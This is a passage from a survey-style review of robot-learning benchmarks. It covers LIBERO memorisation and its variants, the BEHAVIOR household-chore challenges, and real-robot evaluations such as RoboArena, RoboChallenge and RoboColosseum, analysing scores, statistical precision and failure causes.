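Zhou and colleagues conclude that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect rote memory of the demonstrations. In one experiment, they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and told a policy to pick up the dressing, and it grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air. The policy also picked up the dressing when the instruction was the meaningless string "fdsgfdsgsd".

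Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, much as a blind baseline for image questions removes the picture. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it had with instructions. When the researchers then named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success rates fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object.

These experiments are strong evidence that the policies often ignored their instructions. But two other results rule out the simplest version of the memorisation claim. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, the success rates of the policies they tested fell to nearly zero. Unlike the script that D'Oro and colleagues used on OSWorld, the policies therefore were not blindly replaying recorded movements. Rewording the instructions also lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score from 97.1%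 to 81.5%, so that model did not ignore language completely.

The policies more likely recognised a familiar scene, began the movement they had learned for it in training, and used the camera images to correct the details. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

Training does little to teach a policy to use the instruction if the scene already identifies the task. Liu and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2023, when detailed representations of the instructions worked no better than simple task labels.

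The Goal suite should be different, because all ten tasks share one layout. In *Libra-VLA*, Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that adding an image encoder to a basic policy raised its score on Long from 76.0% to 89.4% but lowered its score on Goal from 86.0% to 69.2%. They suspect that the extra visual detail encouraged the policy to rely on shortcuts in the images. However, Fei and colleagues report that removing the instructions lowered scores significantly only on the Long suite. This is puzzling, because a policy without an instruction should have to guess which of the ten Goal tasks to do, unless small differences between the starting scenes reveal the task.

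### Later models and more varied training

The problem was less general than the first perturbation results suggested. π0 and π0.5 differ by about 4 points on the standard tasks but by 37.5 points on LIBERO-Plus. Neither had trained on the variants, so a policy can learn from LIBERO's repetitive demonstrations without becoming as brittle as π0. Zhou and colleagues mention π0.5's larger network and more diverse training data as reasons it tolerates moved objects better.

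More varied demonstrations also help, though unevenly. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score for changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the one for changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software produced the training scenes and the test variants, so part of the gain may again come from the test scenes closely resembling the training scenes.

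In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training on the variants even made some results worse. It raised Libra-VLA's total from 79.5% to 82.3%, mostly by improving results with changed camera views, but it lowered the model's score for reworded instructions from 92.7% to 83.2% and for changed starting poses from 48.8% to 41.8%. π0.5 scored 75.7% after they trained it on the variants, well below the 84.3% that the published model scored in *DeepInsight II* without such training. The rest of the training method evidently matters as much as the variety of scenes.

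A policy can also do better without any new demonstrations. PREM's visual memory raised π0.5's score when objects were moved from 25.7% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the Object suite, where the score rose from 16.2% to 67.4%. The average gain on the other three suites was about 6 points.

Zhang and colleagues built a harness around a version of the π0.5 policy, which they left unchanged. A language model plans the task and uses ordinary control software to move the arm near the right object. It calls the policy only for delicate steps such as grasping, and can try again if a step fails. On LIBERO-PRO, this system beat the strongest comparable one by 38.6 points. On standard LIBERO, it scored 96.0%, only slightly more than the 95.3% the policy scored alone.

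This suggests that the policy had learned grasping skills that work in other places, and failed largely because it didn't bring the arm to the right object. The comparison is not entirely equal, since the system also used depth images and had practised each task on one reference version. But the result is hard to explain if the policy had memorised only complete movements.

### Are the variants saturating too?

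The best model in Fei and colleagues' first comparison scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus without training on the variants. A year later, *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% for its model, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. The new model scored 96.2% with changed starting poses, the hardest change for π0 and ABot-M0. Changed camera views and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for it.

LIBERO-Plus is approaching saturation but can still distinguish between models. If both models tried all 10,030 variants, a gap of 2.1 points between them would be more than four times its standard error. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared its own models on a sample of 1,506 variants. At that sample size, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the same gap could be due to chance.

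Researchers should also check older scores before using them for comparison. Fei and colleagues published a score of 79.0% for π0 with noisy images, but *DeepInsight II* got 18.7%, and other groups that tested the public model got 16% to 20%. The original figure made π0's total about 7 points higher than in the new test. The maintainers of LIBERO-Plus are investigating the discrepancy.

LIBERO-PRO has more headroom, at least when objects move and no planner helps the policy, but its results are less precise. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official rules and runs 200 attempts for each combination of suite and change, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

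### Starting from a robot's own mistakes

All of these tests begin before the robot has done anything. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts the policy under test just after a mistake, such as knocking over a bowl or missing a grasp, and requires it to finish the task. The researchers collected 2,178 such situations by running six models on the original tasks. A vision-language model located the point in each video where the attempt went wrong, and the researchers retrieved the matching state from the simulator.

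The benchmark has four levels of difficulty. At the first level, the robot only has to repeat the failed action. At the second, it has to adjust the action, for instance because the object has moved slightly. At the third, it must first repair the damage, for example by recovering a displaced bowl. At the fourth, something that was not part of the task is now in the way and has to be moved.

OpenVLA-OFT scored 94.5% to 98.4% on the ordinary suites but only 15.6% to 32.6% after a failure. All six models tested scored zero at the fourth level on the largest set of tasks. Other figures for individual levels need checking, because π0 and OpenVLA-OFT have identical scores in seven of 16 cases, which may be a copying error.

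The drop is partly due to how the researchers chose the situations. They kept only states that had followed a failure, and some of the tested models belong to the same families as those that had failed. The ordinary suites were not filtered this way. The paper's main results also don't include a human score, so they don't show how hard the situations are for a person controlling the same arm.

Still, the low scores suggest that the standard demonstrations hardly teach a policy how to recover. People recorded successful attempts, so there are few recoveries to imitate. To test whether more would help, four people recorded 3,184 of them. After training on a mixture that included these recordings, OpenVLA-OFT improved by only 0.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the suite.

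How often a policy uses new camera images also affects recovery. These policies usually choose a series of movements and carry them all out before using another image. Recovery rates fell as the researchers lengthened the series from 4 movements to 32. With a long series, the arm may continue towards the plate after the bowl has slipped from its gripper.

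## BEHAVIOR, a test of long household chores in simulation

The chores in BEHAVIOR take a person about six minutes on average, much longer than the tasks in LIBERO. A simulated robot has to drive through a house and use two arms to do them. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge met 26% of the goal conditions on average and completed 12% of its attempts. In 2026, the winner met 68% and completed 48%, although the challenge had twice as many chores and allowed less time for each.

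### Choosing and defining the chores

*BEHAVIOR* (2021) presented the first version, with 100 chores. It described three difficulties in turning a chore into a test: people disagree about what the chore involves, a simulator has to reproduce it, and evaluators need a way to score it.

The larger *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) has 1,000 activities, which researchers chose using a survey that asked people, "what do you want robots to do for you?" The activities take place in 50 virtual scenes, such as houses, gardens and offices, with more than 9,000 objects. The simulator, OmniGibson, models liquids and soft objects as well as rigid ones.

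A formal language called BDDL defines each activity by its starting conditions and goal conditions. A condition is a statement that the simulator can check, such as "the milk is inside the fridge". An invented chore, clearing up after breakfast, could have these conditions:

| Object | Starting condition | Goal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | On the kitchen table | Inside the fridge |
| Jam | On the kitchen table | Inside the fridge |
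| Plate | On the kitchen table | Inside the sink |
| Lamp | Switched on | Switched off |

The robot may meet the goal conditions in any order and with either hand. The challenge organisers also make several versions of each chore, with different positions for the robot and the relevant objects, so a policy cannot succeed just by replaying recorded movements.

### Three conditions out of four

The official ranking uses the Q-score, which is the share of goal conditions that hold at the end of an attempt, averaged over all attempts and chores. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, if a goal can be met in several ways, the score uses the one the robot came closest to completing.

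Suppose a robot puts away the milk and jam and switches off the lamp, but drops the plate on the floor every time. It scores 3/4 on each attempt, so its Q-score is 0.75 even though it never finishes the chore. A second robot finishes the chore in seven of ten attempts and achieves nothing in the other three. Its Q-score is 0.70, so it ranks lower, though many people would prefer it.

Real results can look like the first robot's. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up in the 2026 challenge, which averaged a Q-score of 0.45 on "picking up toys" over 30 attempts without completing the chore once. The full success rate is therefore worth reading alongside the Q-score.

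### The 2025 challenge

The first challenge used 50 of the 1,000 activities. For each one, the organisers provided 200 demonstrations by people who steered the simulated robot remotely. The 10,000 demonstrations last more than 1,200 hours in total, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025). The robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms with grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. It had twice the average human time for each chore.

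All 18 teams on the leaderboard reported results on ten public versions of each chore, and four scored zero. The organisers tested the top five teams on ten hidden versions. Robot Learning Collective, a team of three independent researchers, won with a Q-score of 0.260 and a full success rate of 12.4% on the hidden versions. Comet, a team from Nvidia, came second with a Q-score of 0.251. With 500 attempts per team, a gap that small could easily be chance. Comet's own report, *Openpi Comet* (2025), gives a score of 0.345 on the public versions, so the leaderboard may have understated what its approach could do.

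Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) explain how the winning system works in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*. They started from π0.5, the vision-language-action model that also does well on LIBERO, and replaced its written instructions with a learned code for each of the 50 chores. This was possible because the test used the same 50 chores as the demonstrations. It included no new chores or unfamiliar types of object, so a high score would not show that a robot could do other chores.

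The team also had to help the policy keep track of its progress. A robot that has just picked up a radio sees almost the same picture as one that is about to put it down. The policy therefore predicts which stage of the chore it has reached each time it plans new movements. The system moves to the next stage when two of the last three predictions are for that stage, and goes back a stage only when all three are for the earlier one.

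### How small errors add up

If a chore has n steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole chore with probability pⁿ. With twenty steps at 95% each, the probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 67% |

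π0.5 averages 96.9% on LIBERO. A robot that did each of twenty steps that reliably would still fail to finish almost half of its chores.

Partial credit falls more slowly than the rate of full completion. If each of the twenty steps meets one goal condition, a robot that has a 95% success rate per step and gets stuck at its first failure meets about 12 conditions on average. Its average Q-score is 0.61, although it completes the whole task in only 36% of its attempts.

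A robot that can recover from failures completes the chore much more often. If it can retry each failed step once, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75% (1 − 0.05²), and it completes the chore 95% of the time. This assumes that a failure leaves everything as it was, which is optimistic, because a dropped plate may roll out of reach.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. Larchenko and colleagues found that the chores their robot never completed usually contained one step that needed great precision or a sequence slightly beyond the model's ability. If nineteen steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the robot completes the whole chore about 8% of the time, and perfecting the other nineteen steps would raise that only to 10%.

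### What the winners saw go wrong

Larchenko and colleagues labelled the causes of failure in 15 of the 50 chores. About a third of the failures came from clumsiness in picking up or releasing objects. Doing steps in the wrong order was another common cause. Some demonstrations continued after the chore was complete, with the robot doing little, which taught the policy to stop too early.

Other failures came from combining two arms with a moving base. The robot sometimes fell backwards while squatting to pick something up, or tried to drive away while one arm was caught. It also sometimes reached a closed fridge with both hands full and failed to continue.

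As in LIBERO, the demonstrations contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. When a human operator failed a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step, so the recording contained only the successful attempt. The robot would miss an object, close its gripper on empty air and then get stuck, because the demonstrations almost never showed a gripper reopening in that situation.

The team added a simple rule that opens the gripper if it is fully closed at a stage where it was never fully closed in the demonstrations. The rule roughly doubled the success rate in selected chores where failed grasps were common. Training on all 50 chores also helped, because the robot sometimes used skills from one chore to recover in another, while policies trained on a single chore never recovered.

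*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) compares an enlarged team's 2025 and 2026 policies on ten chores. The rate of full success rose from 20% to 36%. Failures due to doing steps in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7 (the counts are fractional because some failures had several causes), partly because the team had cut the idle endings from the demonstrations. But failures due to clumsiness rose slightly, from 29.8 to 32.2, and made up about half of the total in 2026. The team suggests this is because more attempts now reach the difficult grasps.

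### The 2026 challenge

The second challenge kept the 50 original chores and added 50 new ones. It also cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. He and colleagues list the top results on 20 hidden versions of each chore:

| Team | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
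| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

A Huawei team named The North Star came fourth in 2025 with 0.120. Scores also rose on the 50 original chores, so the large overall rise is not due to easier new ones. IF1001, the team of He and colleagues, scored 0.588 on the public versions of the original chores, compared with 0.261 for the 2025 winner.

IF1001 built its system on Cosmos 3, an Nvidia model that predicts upcoming video frames together with the robot's movements. The team first tried π0.5 and reports a substantial improvement after switching to Cosmos 3. It trained the model on all 100 chores, then added small networks that specialise in groups of chores or in picking, placing, opening and closing.

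The system can do much more than it does reliably. When the team counted only its best result for each version of each chore from all its past test runs, the Q-score rose to 0.891 and full success to 79.5%. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids teams to submit results chosen this way.

Scores on the public versions can also be misleading. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a public Q-score of 0.641 for A²-MEAS, the system that Anyverse entered, but Anyverse scored 0.498 on the hidden versions. The developers may have improved the system after submitting it or chosen models that happened to suit the public versions. IF1001 scored almost the same on both.

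General-purpose language models can now do some of these chores too. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra practise on training versions of 27 chores, where it could save and restore the scene, study human demonstrations and write notes for itself. In the test, it had only its notes, the robot's cameras and a few tools for measuring positions and moving the robot. On the 14 chores where the team used it, Astra scored 0.639, while the team's trained policy scored 0.108. This gap exaggerates Astra's general advantage, because the team picked chores on which the policy was weak. Each attempt cost tens of dollars and took about 17 times as long as the robot's movements alone.

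He and colleagues mention another system based on Astra that completed 37% of the 100 chores, with one attempt at each. The Wilson interval is 28% to 47%, so this system may be as good as IF1001's or clearly worse. The Astra-based system used more than 70 million tokens per chore, including preparation.

*RoboHarness* (2026) describes a much cheaper approach, which gives the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tools for controlling the robot, with no further training. Using instructions that a person wrote for each chore, the model scored 0.445 on ten of the 2025 chores. IF1001's system averaged about 0.63 on the same ten chores with less time.

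In *What Actually Matters?*, Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested earlier teams' techniques on all 100 chores, using a model based on the 2025 winner's. They found that the benefits did not carry over uniformly to new tasks and environments.

### Is the simulator the problem?

A critic could argue that BEHAVIOR is hard partly because its simulator is slow and imperfect. When six copies share one graphics processor, each runs much slower than real time, at about 5.5 steps per second when a second of simulated time has 30 steps. The Atari emulator can run about a thousand times as many frames per second, so it is impractical to train an agent on BEHAVIOR for billions of frames, as Agent57 was on Atari games.

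*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* estimates that 1,000 attempts would take 1,275 hours, or 53 days, if run one after another. Larchenko and colleagues finished a test of that size in about 20 hours on eight machines, for about $300. The time and expense make it harder to train by trial and error and to measure performance on each chore precisely, though they don't make any single attempt harder. In the official test, the organisers had only enough computing power to check the top few entries on hidden versions.

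Technical faults are a more direct problem. During the 2026 challenge, the organisers corrected wrong joint speeds and depth videos in the demonstrations, and a fault in the state of light switches. Larchenko and colleagues found that what Astra learned with a lighter robot base and different cameras did not transfer to the official setup. Some of what a system learns therefore applies only to the particular simulated robot it trained on.

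But the simulator's physics cannot explain most of the failures. IF1001's best results show that at least 79.5% of the public versions can be completed, about twice as many as its system completes in a normal run. Scores on the original chores also more than doubled within a year in much the same simulator. Robot Learning Collective argues that the main failures closely match those of real robots that learn by imitation.

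The demonstrations better explain part of the difficulty. They contain few recoveries from mistakes and do not always match the test. In the "cook bacon" chore, seven of the ten public versions in 2026 had the bacon on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in the demonstrations. The team's score on that chore fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero, though it also failed the three versions without this mismatch.

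It is also unclear how well people would do under the same rules. The people who recorded the demonstrations could repeat failed steps, and Larchenko and colleagues report that even human operators often failed the most precise steps. A perfect score could therefore be well above what a person could achieve with the same controls and no retries.

In other ways, the simulator makes the chores easier than they would be in a real home. It pauses while a model computes its next action, and the 2026 rules allow an average of one second of computing per step, 30 times the step's simulated length. Its depth readings are also nearly perfect. Positions that Astra's tools calculated from them were wrong by at most about a thousandth of a millimetre. Faulty depth readings caused most of the modular robot's failures in the real homes where Gervet and colleagues tested it.

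## Tests on real robots

Robots can now learn some chores from 100 demonstrations, but they still fail at most tasks they have not practised. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight AI systems on real robots in autumn 2026. Without practice, no system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts at any type of task. After training on 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, the best policy for a two-armed robot succeeded in 94% of its attempts.

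Physical trials avoid the simplifications of a simulator such as BEHAVIOR's, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat one exactly.

### Why physical trials are hard to repeat

People have to watch the robot during each trial, stop it before it breaks anything, and put the objects back afterward. RoboColosseum used up to 30 full-time operators for this work. In 41 days they ran about 13,900 trials, or roughly 340 a day across all sites. For safety, they stopped testing one policy on a drawer after a single trial and another on a microwave after nine.

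Few research groups can afford to test on real robots. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post by a former organiser of a contest for home robots at Meta, reports that about 60 teams entered the simulated part and that the organisers briefly tested three of them on a real robot. The post adds that the $25,000 robot was probably too expensive for the contest to catch on.

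Robots, cameras and rooms also change over time. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that the cheaper arms in their fleet break down much more often than the expensive ones, that cameras slowly shift, and that the light differs from day to day. In their experience, a measured success rate can go from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, even when the model, task and objects stay the same.

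The person who lays out the objects can also change the result. Yakefu and colleagues had three kinds of tester run the same models on two tasks. Testers who had recorded the demonstrations tried to place objects as they had in the recordings. Newcomers who had read only the instructions got less stable results, partly because they did not know how much the positions should vary. The models' developers got the best results. They placed a box in seemingly random positions, but a plot showed that they had found a "sweet spot" where the robot tended to succeed.

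Success rates of 70% in one laboratory and 60% in another may be weak evidence of which policy is better. RoboArena avoids comparing such figures by running two policies one after the other in the same place. RoboChallenge runs every policy on the same set of robots.

### RoboArena's blind comparisons

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, set up a network of seven universities that all use the same type of robot arm on a movable table. When an evaluator requests two policies, a central server picks them at random without revealing their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs the first policy, then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second.

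The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and explains the choice. The next comparison can use a different task in a different room. Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently.

The policies run on their developers' computers, so a company can enter a model without handing it over. Evaluators earn a credit for each comparison they run, and they can use it for a comparison involving one of their own policies.

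### From preferences to a ranking

The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every policy an ability, θ, and assumes that policy A beats policy B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A computer then finds the abilities that make the recorded preferences most probable. Suppose A wins 30 of 40 comparisons with B, and B wins 20 of 30 with C. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C. In this model, the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if the two were never compared. A's ability is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than B's, and B's is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than C's.

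The model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. But if a task is so hard that both policies fail, the evaluator learns little about which is better, and a policy may be good at opening drawers and bad at folding towels. Atreya and colleagues therefore added groups of tasks with different difficulties, in which each policy can do better or worse than its general ability suggests. Leaving ties aside, the probability that A wins is

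Σ vₜ × aₜ × (1 − bₜ)

where vₜ is the share of comparisons that belong to group t, and aₜ and bₜ are the chances that A and B succeed in that group. A wins if it succeeds and B fails. Suppose half the tasks are moderate, with success rates of 80% for A and 50% for B, and half are hard, with rates of 10% and 3%. Then A alone succeeds in about 25% of comparisons and B alone in 6%. In the remaining 69%, both succeed or both fail. The computer estimates the groups from the preferences too, so nobody has to label the tasks.

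To check the method, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the task of every comparison. The 612 comparisons produced 4,284 trials of seven policies, and the average progress scores from these trials gave a reference ranking. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched it much better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

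This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference ranking used the same tasks and rooms as the paired comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. The check is good evidence that a few comparisons can replace testing every policy on every task, but weaker evidence that the ranking would hold for tasks the evaluators did not think of.

RoboArena had grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 trials by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). In the original paper, Atreya and colleagues warned that they had not studied evaluators who deliberately tamper with results. In June 2026, Karl Pertsch, one of the project's founders, announced that the maintainers had found "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and taken steps against it, according to *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026).

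According to the blog post on robotics leaderboards, some teams volunteered as evaluators but often did not finish the comparisons the server assigned them. This can bias win rates unless the comparisons are missing at random. For example, if a policy wins 30 of 60 comparisons and someone drops ten of its losses, its recorded win rate rises from 50% to 60%. Hiding the policies' names makes it harder to drop losses selectively, although a team may recognise how its own policy moves. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

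### RoboChallenge's 30 table tasks

RoboChallenge started with ten robots of four types and a benchmark called Table30. Its 30 tasks take place on or around a table and include stacking bowls, watering a plant and plugging in a network cable. Developers can download up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task. Their model runs on their own computer and receives images from the robot's cameras over the internet. It sends back movement commands, which the robot carries out in order.

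The organisers keep some demonstrations out of the training data to make the starting positions repeatable. Before each trial, the tester sees the first image of one of these demonstrations laid over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues found that this method gave steadier results than those of the testers who had recorded the demonstrations.

Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 300 in total. Besides the success rate, each policy gets a progress score of up to ten points per trial. In the drawer task, the robot earns two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning its gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for moving its arm back. It loses half a point for every retry. A robot can succeed with nine points, since success doesn't require moving the arm back, or fail after earning five.

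Some developers train a separate copy of their model for each task, and others train one "generalist" model on many tasks. The table combines the first results with those in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). The date for DM0 comes from Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*.

| Policy | Date | Training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | October 2025 | One copy per task | 42.7% |
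| π0 | October 2025 | One copy per task | 28.3% |
| CogACT | October 2025 | One copy per task | 11.7% |
| π0.5 | October 2025 | Generalist | 17.7% |
| π0 | October 2025 | Generalist | 9.0% |
| DM0 | February 2026 | Generalist | 37% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | June 2026 | Generalist | 45% |

The best generalist score rose from about 18% to 45% in eight months, slightly above the best score of the specialised copies in the first round. Qwen-RobotManip's lead over DM0 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Differences of a point or so could easily be due to chance at this sample size. In the original paper, the ranking implies 128 successes for the specialised π0.5, but the detailed results add up to 131.

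Success also varies between tasks more than an average shows. In the detailed results, the specialised π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials on three tasks and failed all ten on seven others. It never sorted the books correctly, yet it earned 60% of the progress points for that task.

Tasks in which the same image can appear at different stages were the hardest, with an average success rate of 5% across all five entries. The models received only the current image, so they could not distinguish the way to a place from the way back. The 2025 winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge had to predict the current stage to solve the same problem.

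RoboChallenge relies on its entrants' honesty. Because the model runs elsewhere, the organisers cannot check that a "generalist" is really one model, or even that no person is steering the robot. Developers could also tune a policy to the fixed starting positions, though Yakefu and colleagues had not seen this happen.

### Practised and unfamiliar tasks

RoboColosseum uses both kinds of test. In its Open Track, operators at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, compared pairs of systems without knowing which they were. They made 5,699 comparisons and invented a new task for each. In its Fine-tune Track, five vision-language-action models each trained on 100 demonstrations of a task and then attempted it 25 times. The track has five tasks for each of four robots: a cheap arm called the SO-101, a Franka research arm, a pair of arms and the humanoid Unitree G1.

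| Robot | Best policy after training | Success rate on the five practised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms | π0.5 | 93.6% |
| Franka arm | π0.5 | 84.0% |
| SO-101 arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
| G1 humanoid | None | 0% |

The two-armed robot's tasks included sweeping with a dustpan and clearing a table, and π0.5 did both in all 25 trials. Only weeks after the first test, these tasks leave little room to measure further improvement. As in LIBERO, the conditions favour the policy, because the researchers recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot.

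In the Open Track, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that the operators had rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. The operators chose the tasks freely and may have favored hard ones, so these rates do not measure how often a robot would succeed at an average chore. The systems also made little partial progress on the hardest tasks.

A good result in one track did not predict a good result in the other. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five vision-language-action models on unfamiliar tasks and first after training. The tracks used different tasks and different starting versions of the models, so this is not a clean comparison of learning and generalising. Still, a robot for one fixed job could need a different model from a general helper.

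RoboColosseum also gives a higher estimate than RoboArena of how many comparisons a ranking needs. A random sample of about 1,100 comparisons put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data, and reaching 95% took about 4,800. Even these estimates may be too low, because a sample of 4,800 contains most of the 5,699 comparisons it is checked against. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each, the two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and the two-armed robot. For the SO-101 they agreed on 59%, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance.

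Choosing the pairs whose order is most uncertain reduces the work to 400 to 500 comparisons for 90% agreement. Simulation could reduce it further. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order on its simulated benchmark RoboLab as on RoboArena. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir and colleagues (2026) move the scenes into a simulator and ask people only to compare the results. Both approaches need regular checks against real robots, since simulation misranked some policies in Gervet and colleagues' navigation tests.

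### Butter and peanut butter

Many robots use a language model to plan and a separate policy to move. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning by letting language models direct a simple robot in tasks related to delivering butter. The best models scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble planning a route in several steps and understanding the people around them. Models with extra training for reasoning about the physical world did no better.

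Those scores date from October 2025 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In RoboColosseum, general-purpose models both planned the task and controlled the robots' arms. Across 901 comparisons with vision-language-action models, they made more progress in 394, less in 265 and the same amount in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 made 12 percentage points more progress than its opponents and GPT-6 Astra 11 points more, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

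In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household challenges, with medals for the teams that met them. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he posted it in September 2025 and demonstrated the tasks himself. The tasks included opening a door with a round knob, spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan, using a key and turning a sock inside out.

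In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published its response, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy can be very hard for machines. The company trained its latest model further on the individual challenges and reported solving a series of them. It considers this a good test of general ability because an outsider chose the tasks. Having an outsider choose prevents the company from picking only tasks that suit the robot, but the company knew the list in advance and could collect demonstrations for each task.

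Robots met nearly all of the first challenges within three months. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson writes that this was about 15 months sooner than he had expected, and sets harder challenges, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away. A medal is evidence that a robot can do a task, but not of how often it succeeds or whether it could do the same task in another kitchen. The list works well as a record of when a task first became possible, but it can't rank two robots that have both earned the same medal.

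### The Beijing half-marathon

Robots have improved even faster at running. In April 2025, humanoid robots ran a 21.1-kilometre half-marathon in Beijing, on a track next to human runners. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. It followed a runner carrying a signalling device, and its team changed its battery three times, which the rules allowed.

In April 2026, an autonomous robot from the phone maker Honor won the robot half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, less than a third of the previous winning time. The human world record is about 57 minutes. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds but lost because a person was steering it remotely and the rules gave autonomous robots an advantage. About 40% of the entrants ran autonomously.

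The winning run shows that a robot's motors, joints, cooling and balance can hold up through almost an hour of fast running, and that it can follow a course without a person at the controls. Both abilities are useful for any robot with legs. But the robot did not have to handle an object, understand an instruction or work out what to do next, and its developers could prepare for one known activity.

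RoboColosseum suggests that a robot's ability to run implies little about its other skills. It tested a different humanoid model from the Honor robot on five tasks, including hanging up keys, folding a towel and loading a washing machine. Five policies made 125 attempts each, and all 625 failed.

In *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here's Why*, Koetsier reports Holson's view that races and boxing matches miss what people want from robots. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, likewise regards the non-sporting events at the Humanoid Robot Games as the true test, because a robot has to notice when something has gone wrong and decide what to do about it. Remote control is an issue in those events too. When Galbot won one at the August 2026 games, the headline of Leiphone's *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠* (2026) stressed that its robot had competed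 without remote control, so autonomy was evidently not yet standard.

### Is a shortage of robot data the reason?

A common explanation for why physical benchmarks last longer is that robots have little data to learn from and practise slowly. Language models can learn from a large part of the internet, but someone has to record most robot demonstrations by hand. The blog post on leaderboards offers some support. It says π0.5 has stayed near the top of robot rankings for much longer than old language models stay near the top of theirs, and partly credits the tens of thousands of hours of real robot data behind it.

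The fast progress on Holson's list and in the half-marathon is consistent with the idea that a shortage of data holds robots back. A team can record enough demonstrations of one chore within days or weeks, and robots can practise running in simulation, where falls do no damage. But nobody can record a hundred demonstrations of every task in every home, so the shortage should hold robots back most on unfamiliar tasks. RoboColosseum's results fit that pattern.

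A benchmark that publishes demonstrations of a fixed list of tasks supplies training data that is supposed to be scarce. Table30 offers up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, but in the first round, copies of π0.5 that were each trained on all the demonstrations for a single task succeeded in only about 43% of trials. This was partly because of the models' design. A policy that receives only the current image can't keep track of which stage of a task it has reached, and more demonstrations would not have changed that. Developers have begun to fix this problem. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a version of its models with short-term and long-term memory.

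The general-purpose models' results are harder to explain by a shortage of robot data alone. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made more progress on unfamiliar tasks than policies trained on large collections of demonstrations from the same type of robot. Knowledge from text and images can evidently replace some practice with a robot, but it has not replaced enough for reliable work, since these models were also at or below the 13% mark in every type of task.

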